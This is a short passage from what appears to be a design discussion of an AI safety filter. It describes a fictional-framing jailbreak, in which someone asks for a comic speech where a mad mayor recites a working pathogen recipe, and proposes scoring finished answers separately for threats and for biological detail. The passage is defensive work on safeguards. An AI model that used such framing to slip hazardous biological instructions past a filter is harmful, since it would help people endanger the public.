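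The filter must also prevent people from choosing the looser threshold for themselves, for example by asking for a comic speech in which a mad mayor recites a working recipe for a pathogen. It should score the finished answer separately for threats and for biological detail, and block it if either score exceeds its limit. A speech in which the mayor threatens the city with a plague could then pass, as long as it didn't explain how to make the pathogen.
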